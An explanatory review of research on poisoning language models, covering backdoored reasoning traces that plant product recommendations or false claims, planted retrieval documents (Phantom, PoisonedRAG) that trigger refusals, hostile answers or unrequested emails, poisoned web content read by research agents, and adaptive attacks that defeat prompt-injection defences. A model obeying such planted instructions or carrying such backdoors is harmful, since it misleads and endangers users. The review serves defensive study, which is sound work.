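| Organic chemistry | Claiming that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | 43% |
| Organic chemistry | Recommending a particular VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic | 69% |
| Organic chemistry | Exaggerating the anonymity that VPNs provide | 22% |
| Mixed programming tasks | Importing an unverified library in web-scraping code | 98% |

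The abstract's claim of more than 70 per cent success is true of the textbook and the library, but the best result across unrelated subjects is just below 70 per cent. The subjects were unrelated in the sense that the training set contained no questions about online privacy, but the altered chemistry traces did contain passages about privacy and the VPN. The model was therefore trained on the recommendation itself and learned to repeat it when privacy came up, rather than inferring a preference for a VPN from chemistry alone.

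In tests on models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more often as model size increased. Later training did little to remove the planted behaviour. Three further passes over clean reasoning data lowered the success rate only from 81 to 80 per cent. The team also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, using 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. This lowered the success rate from 60 to 51 per cent, but the model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test also fell, from 63.8 to 51.2 per cent. The team had the resources to run this experiment only on a model with 3 billion parameters.

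Filtering the traces meant losing many clean ones. A perplexity threshold that removed 15 per cent of the poisoned traces also removed 18 per cent of the clean ones. The team then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace for logical consistency. When the target topic was also chemistry, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent caught 4 per cent of the poisoned traces, and one with a rate of 14 per cent caught 18 per cent. On s1K, the second threshold would remove about 139 clean examples along with two of the ten poisoned ones.

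The rater did better when the target topic was privacy, since a passage about VPNs is out of place in a chemistry problem. A simpler version of the attack, which added the extra material to the end of the trace, was also easier to catch. The team did not try the task-specific rules from the earlier paper, although a rule against product recommendations in chemistry solutions seems suited to this case.

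### Where the benchmark gain comes from

According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the poisoned dataset also improves benchmark scores by 10 to 15 per cent, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. In the VPN advertising experiment, scores rose from 78.0 to 88.2 per cent on MATH-500, from 39.4 to 51.0 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and from 20.0 to 33.3 on AIME24 (a mathematics competition). AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the gain there is four more correct answers. In the VPN anonymity experiment, the gain on GPQA was only 6.1 points.

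These gains are measured against the original model, before any training on reasoning traces. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same dataset without the poison. The paper includes such a model only as the starting point of a graph on poisoning rates, where benchmark scores stay roughly level as the poison increases, so the gain comes from the clean traces. A developer who could choose between the poisoned dataset and the original s1K would have no reason to prefer the poisoned one. Developers have an incentive to use the poisoned data only when the attacker offers useful data that nobody else has published in clean form. They also have no such incentive for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, whose scores fell after training on the reasoning data.

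Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), with Chaudhari as fourth of seven authors, made a fairer comparison in an earlier paper, *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1K with and without poison. On MATH-500, the original model scored 84.0 per cent, the clean-trained model 89.0 and the most heavily poisoned one 89.8. On AIME24, the scores were 26.7, 43.3 and 33.3 per cent, so the poisoned model beat the original but not the clean-trained one.

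### Why reasoning can resist poison

Foerster and colleagues also had much less success with their attack. They altered reasoning traces so that the model would start on one problem, treat it as equivalent to another and solve that one instead. They split the poison across examples, with one linking problem A to problem B and another linking B to C, so that no single example showed the full route from A to C. The questions and final answers in the training data stayed correct, and the problem itself served as the trigger.

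At a poisoning rate of 17.4 per cent, the model's reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 63.75 per cent of tests, but only 14 per cent of final answers were about the wrong problem. Adding special markers to the training data raised the share of such answers to 19.25 per cent. Chains of three links appeared in at most 3 per cent of tests. Usually the model reasoned about the wrong problem and then answered the right one. Foerster and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this from the poisoned examples, because each one paired diverted reasoning with a correct answer. The model openly corrected itself less often, in 17 of 680 traces.

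*Thought-Transfer* used a much lower poisoning rate than Foerster's attack and succeeded far more often, probably because most of its goals were easier. A model can recommend a textbook and still answer the question correctly, whereas Foerster's attack had to replace the answer. The attempts to plant false claims about aromaticity and VPNs had intermediate success rates, 43 and 22 per cent, and they also had to overcome what the model had already learned. The library import replaced something correct too, but only a name in a line of code.

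### Counts, rates and finished models

Both of Chaudhari's papers used small training sets, so their relevance to commercial models depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share. In an instruction-tuning set of a million samples, the attacker might need 25 poisoned samples if the number is fixed and 2,500 if the share is fixed. The papers' tests of poisoning rate cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the number and the share rose together.

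Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents more than on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The number of poisoned samples was also the main factor when they fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples. They tested only a few simple behaviours and did not check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages.

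Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack. A set with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, possibly because clean data seldom contradicts what a model memorises about a rare, distinctive trigger, while every other sample can weaken a general preference. Chaudhari's targeted attacks resemble the trigger case because they are confined to one topic, but ordinary training data may well include clean examples on that topic, which would dilute the poison.

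If filtering fails, a defender can examine the finished model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover their triggers. The best method tested about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had included it among the candidates, which a real defender could not do. Such a search is also poorly suited to Chaudhari's attacks, whose trigger is a topic rather than a fixed word.

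Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models scored up to 10 points differently from clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Comparing scores could be an easy way to spot possible poisoning, but only for a defender who has a clean version of the model. Draganov and colleagues had some success detecting planted preferences with automated interviews of the finished model, though less when a preference needed a password to appear. An interviewer looking for Chaudhari's targeted bias would have to ask about the right topic, since his poisoned models gave no or almost no biased answers on other topics.

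## Planted documents in retrieval systems and the testing of defences

An attacker can poison a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system by planting a document in the collection it searches, rather than by tampering with training data. In *Phantom* (2024), joint first authors Chaudhari and Giorgio Severi and their colleagues showed that a single planted document can act as a backdoor.

### How a document can wait for a trigger

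In a RAG system, the retriever fetches documents and the generator, a language model, answers from them. The retriever turns each query and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The *Phantom* experiments used the retrievers DPR, Contriever and a version of Contriever trained further on search queries. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence against planted documents, still describes retrievers such as DPR and Contriever as standard.

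Suppose a travel assistant reads the five hotel reviews most similar to each query, and an attacker wants it to disparage a chain called Marlowe. The planted review has to reach the top five when, and only when, a query mentions Marlowe. When the researchers tried documents that simply repeated the trigger (in this example, the name "Marlowe"), none reached the top five, because the retriever responds to the meaning of the whole query.

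They therefore adjusted the document's text to make the following loss as low as possible:

L = s₀ − s₁

Here s₀ is the document's average similarity to sample queries without the trigger, and s₁ is its average similarity to queries with it. Suppose the planted review scores 0.84 and 0.80 on two questions about Marlowe, and 0.41 and 0.45 on two questions about other hotels. Then L = 0.43 − 0.82 = −0.39. If the fifth-best genuine review scores 0.75 on every question, the assistant reads the planted review for both Marlowe questions but not for the other two.

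The loss depends on the gap between the scores, not on where the cut-off lies. A review that scored 0.70 on the Marlowe questions and 0.20 on the others would have a better loss, −0.50, but it would never reach the assistant. Some words also change a query's embedding too little for any document to score reliably higher on queries that contain the word than on those that don't. The researchers tried the retrieval attack on 198 words taken from real queries, and it succeeded more than once for only about half of them.

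In the second stage, the attacker adds an instruction to the document. If the generator would otherwise ignore the instruction, the attacker also adds more text, optimised to make the generator comply. Researchers call an instruction hidden this way a prompt injection because it diverts the model from the user's task.

### What one document achieved

The main experiments used Contriever as the retriever and MS MARCO as the dataset, a collection of more than 8 million passages with about a million user queries. The triggers were well-known names. The researchers tested each on 25 real queries that contained it and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows how often four open models behaved as the attacker wanted, first without the planted document and then with it.

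| Goal | Trigger | Gemma-2B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to answer | iPhone | 52.0% to 93.3% | 13.3% to 88.0% | 49.3% to 80.0% | 6.7% to 74.6% |
| Refusal to answer | Netflix | 50.7% to 86.7% | 33.3% to 97.3% | 57.3% to 85.3% | 12.0% to 93.3% |
| Refusal to answer | Spotify | 50.7% to 92.0% | 16.0% to 100.0% | 57.3% to 66.7% | 18.6% to 81.3% |
| Biased opinion | Amazon | 0% to 80.0% | 0% to 89.3% | 0% to 82.7% | 0% to 88.0% |
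| Biased opinion | LeBron James | 0% to 90.7% | 0% to 81.3% | 0% to 82.7% | 0% to 96.0% |
| Biased opinion | Xbox | 0% to 88.0% | 0% to 88.0% | 0% to 84.0% | 0% to 85.3% |

The refusal figures overstate the attack's effect because some models often refused anyway. Gemma-7B refused 57.3 per cent of the Spotify queries without poisoning and 66.7 per cent with it. Gemma-2B refused 93.3 per cent of the iPhone queries, but the retriever found the planted document for only 90.7 per cent of them, so the document did not cause at least a few of those refusals.

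The biased opinions are clearer evidence, since none appeared without the attack, but they were crude. In the paper's examples, each biased answer contains a stock declaration of hatred for the brand or person, which a user would notice at once. Llama 3 in particular tended to then answer the question anyway. A subtler bias would be more useful to an attacker, but the experiments did not measure one.

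Success also depended on the retriever. In the table, Contriever failed to retrieve the planted document for at most 10.7 per cent of queries, while the other two retrievers failed for between 6.7 and 62 per cent, depending on the trigger. A document optimised for Contriever reached the top five results of its further-trained version only 16 per cent of the time, and never reached the top five of DPR. An attacker therefore usually needs white-box access to the retriever or a closely related one. Knowing the collection matters much less, since a document built with MS MARCO queries reached the top five in a different collection every time.

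The more harmful outputs were harder to obtain. With BMW as the trigger, Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52 per cent of tests and Llama 3 produced a death threat in 28 per cent. Neither happened without the optimised text. Llama 3 misused a tool more often, in 64 per cent of tests, by sending an email that nobody had requested.

The researchers also tried the refusal attack on two closed models, without optimising any text for them. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused between 50.7 and 68.0 per cent of queries, and GPT-4 refused between 10.7 and 25.3 per cent. The paper gives no refusal rates for these models without the attack, so it is hard to tell how many refusals the planted document caused.

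The last test used NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, an application that answers questions about files on the user's computer. The researchers did not know which retriever it used, but a document optimised for Contriever still ranked first for a question about Xbox and produced a hostile answer. They then loaded about 50,000 Enron emails and planted a document with "credit" as its trigger. A query containing that word made the application print the retrieved emails. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a few queries and reported no success rate. They disclosed it to NVIDIA.

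### Planting false answers

A few months before *Phantom*, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described a different way to poison a collection. The attacker chooses questions in advance, with a false answer for each, and plants five texts per question. Each text has one part that makes the retriever select it and another that supports the false answer. In a collection of nearly 2.7 million texts, the attack succeeded for 97 per cent of the chosen questions, although the attacker had no access to the retriever or the language model. The attack in a follow-up paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one text per question.

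A *Phantom* document targets every query that contains its trigger, however the user phrases it, whereas a *PoisonedRAG* attacker must prepare new texts for each question. The *PoisonedRAG* texts contain false statements rather than instructions. Zou and colleagues argue that this makes them harder to detect, because earlier work had shown that detectors can catch injected instructions with few false alarms.

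Later tests of planted answers have produced much lower success rates. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) planted six passages per question and tested five models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, each reading ten passages per question. The models gave the planted answer in about 15 to 22 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell by 8.5 to 15.5 percentage points. In a test where the model always saw all six planted passages alongside two that supported the correct answer, it gave the planted answer 22.8 per cent of the time when the planted passages varied in wording and 4.0 per cent when they were near-identical copies.

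Lee and Kim also warn that the attack success rate does not count refusals and other wrong answers, which together made up 47 to 66 per cent of outputs under attack. However, these outcomes were slightly more common without the attack, at 52 to 71 per cent, so the poison probably did not cause most of them. The totals are high partly because the benchmark marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches an accepted one.

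### Poisoning what research agents read

Many systems now search the live web instead of a fixed collection. A deep-research agent breaks a question into many searches and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that although these searches vary from run to run, they often return the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. An attacker can add text to a page that search engines already rank highly, without optimising a document for a retriever.

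Zhang and colleagues tested three open agents on 176 questions in 11 topic groups. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product, without changing anything on the real web. Altering one page per topic put the invented name in 22 to 37 per cent of all reports, and in 38 to 51 per cent of those from runs where the agent received the altered text. No run on weight-loss supplements received it, because too few pages on that topic appeared repeatedly in the searches.

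All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current commercial products. The researchers did not attack these products because that would have meant publishing false text. They did count the products' citations, and 12.1 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's led to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's equivalent, so the risk may differ considerably between products.

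After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements changed their moderation practices and reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers this way. Zhang and colleagues then asked one of the agents 460 questions about supplements, and 10 per cent of the agent's reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

### Keeping poison out and limiting its influence

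*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of defence: controls on where documents come from, filters on what the retriever returns, limits on the influence of documents that get through, and rules on who may retrieve what. *Phantom* discusses several of these but does not test any.

Strict access control suits a company archive, where few people need to add documents. Provenance checks go further by verifying each document's source, for example with a digital signature. Someone has to issue the keys and decide which sources to trust, and the *Phantom* researchers found it unclear who would do this for RAG systems. Both measures also shrink the collection. A travel assistant that accepted reviews only from approved authors would lose most of them.

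Zhang and colleagues measured how a crude version of this defence affects report quality by blocking eight user-generated sites. The average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking harms the reports because, they argue, automated scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for restaurant tips, but their measurements do not demonstrate it. A fixed list of sites also misses other places where the public can post.

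Filtering by perplexity has the same weakness here as in Chaudhari's distillation experiments. The promotional text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter for high-perplexity text would have discarded the posts instead. Text optimised token by token, as in *Phantom*, tends to be less natural and easier to catch, though the *Phantom* researchers expect determined attackers to get around such filters.

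Certified aggregation offers a guarantee for retrieval, much as SafeNet does for training. The method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone and then combines the answers. If each of five reviews forms its own group, one planted review can corrupt only one of the five answers. Combining the answers is harder than counting SafeNet's votes, because correct answers can be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha". The model also has to run several times per query, and it may miss answers that depend on facts from different passages.

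The guarantee is well suited to *Phantom*, which plants a single document. It would offer little protection against the six planted passages in Lee and Kim's benchmark if they filled most of the ten places, because the attacker would then control most of the groups.

### Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Defences without a guarantee depend on tests, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that most such tests are too easy. The paper covers defences against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model produce forbidden content. Chaudhari is one of its 14 authors, and the contribution statement credits him only with the editing and final framing that all the authors shared.

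Many researchers test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks. A defence can do well on such a static test by recognising the attacks on the list, so a good result is little evidence that it will stop new ones. An adaptive attack is designed to beat the specific defence being tested. Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works, and researchers working on image classifiers adopted the same assumption after simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke published defences. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers working on language models have largely ignored this lesson.

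They tested 12 defences from four families, and the table gives the main results.

| Family | How the defences are meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions remind the model of its real task or tell it to avoid harm | Over 95% against all three |
| Training (3) | The model trains on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | A separate model checks for suspicious text | About 90% or more against three, 71% against the fourth |
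| Secret knowledge (2) | A hidden test reveals whether text has diverted the model | Over 80% for one; 76% for the other, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, the rate rose from 2 per cent in a static test to 96 per cent in an adaptive one.

The researchers used three kinds of automated attack. One uses gradients from inside the model, one trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one has a language model repeatedly revise its most promising attempts. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of these, while at least one participant succeeded in each. This compares many people's combined attempts with a single run of the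 search per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

Most attempts in the contest failed. Against MELON, one of the secret-knowledge defences, at most 2.4 per cent of submissions succeeded on any model, and on five of the six models the success rate was lower than without it. A defence may still stop casual attackers even if a persistent attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call useful but limited.

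Attackers in the study had large computing budgets because the aim was to test whether a defence could fail, not how much computing it would take to break it. Even so, successful automated searches often needed few queries, with medians ranging from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence.

The researchers tested different defences with different benchmarks and attacks, so the percentages are not a valid way to rank the defences. Results also varied with the underlying model. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75 per cent of cases with no defence, 47 per cent with one of the prompting defences and 81 per cent with one of the filters. Two of the filters also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

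### Security by system design

Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences that try to make the whole system safe even if the model inside it can be fooled. A prominent example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Five of that paper's ten authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

In these designs, the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to find an invoice and forward it to the accounts department, the plan contains those two steps, and text in the invoice cannot add a third. Nasr and colleagues did not test such designs because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They caution that the approach suits only some tasks and makes the system less useful. For example, an assistant told to do whatever the latest email asks cannot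 plan its actions before reading the email. The researchers recommend testing these designs on such tasks, where the right action depends partly on the untrusted text.

A fixed plan would have blocked the unrequested emails in *Phantom*, since sending one was not part of the user's task. It would do much less against *Phantom*'s biased opinions or the false answers in *PoisonedRAG*. In those attacks the system retrieves and summarises documents, just as the user wanted, and the harm comes from what the documents contain.
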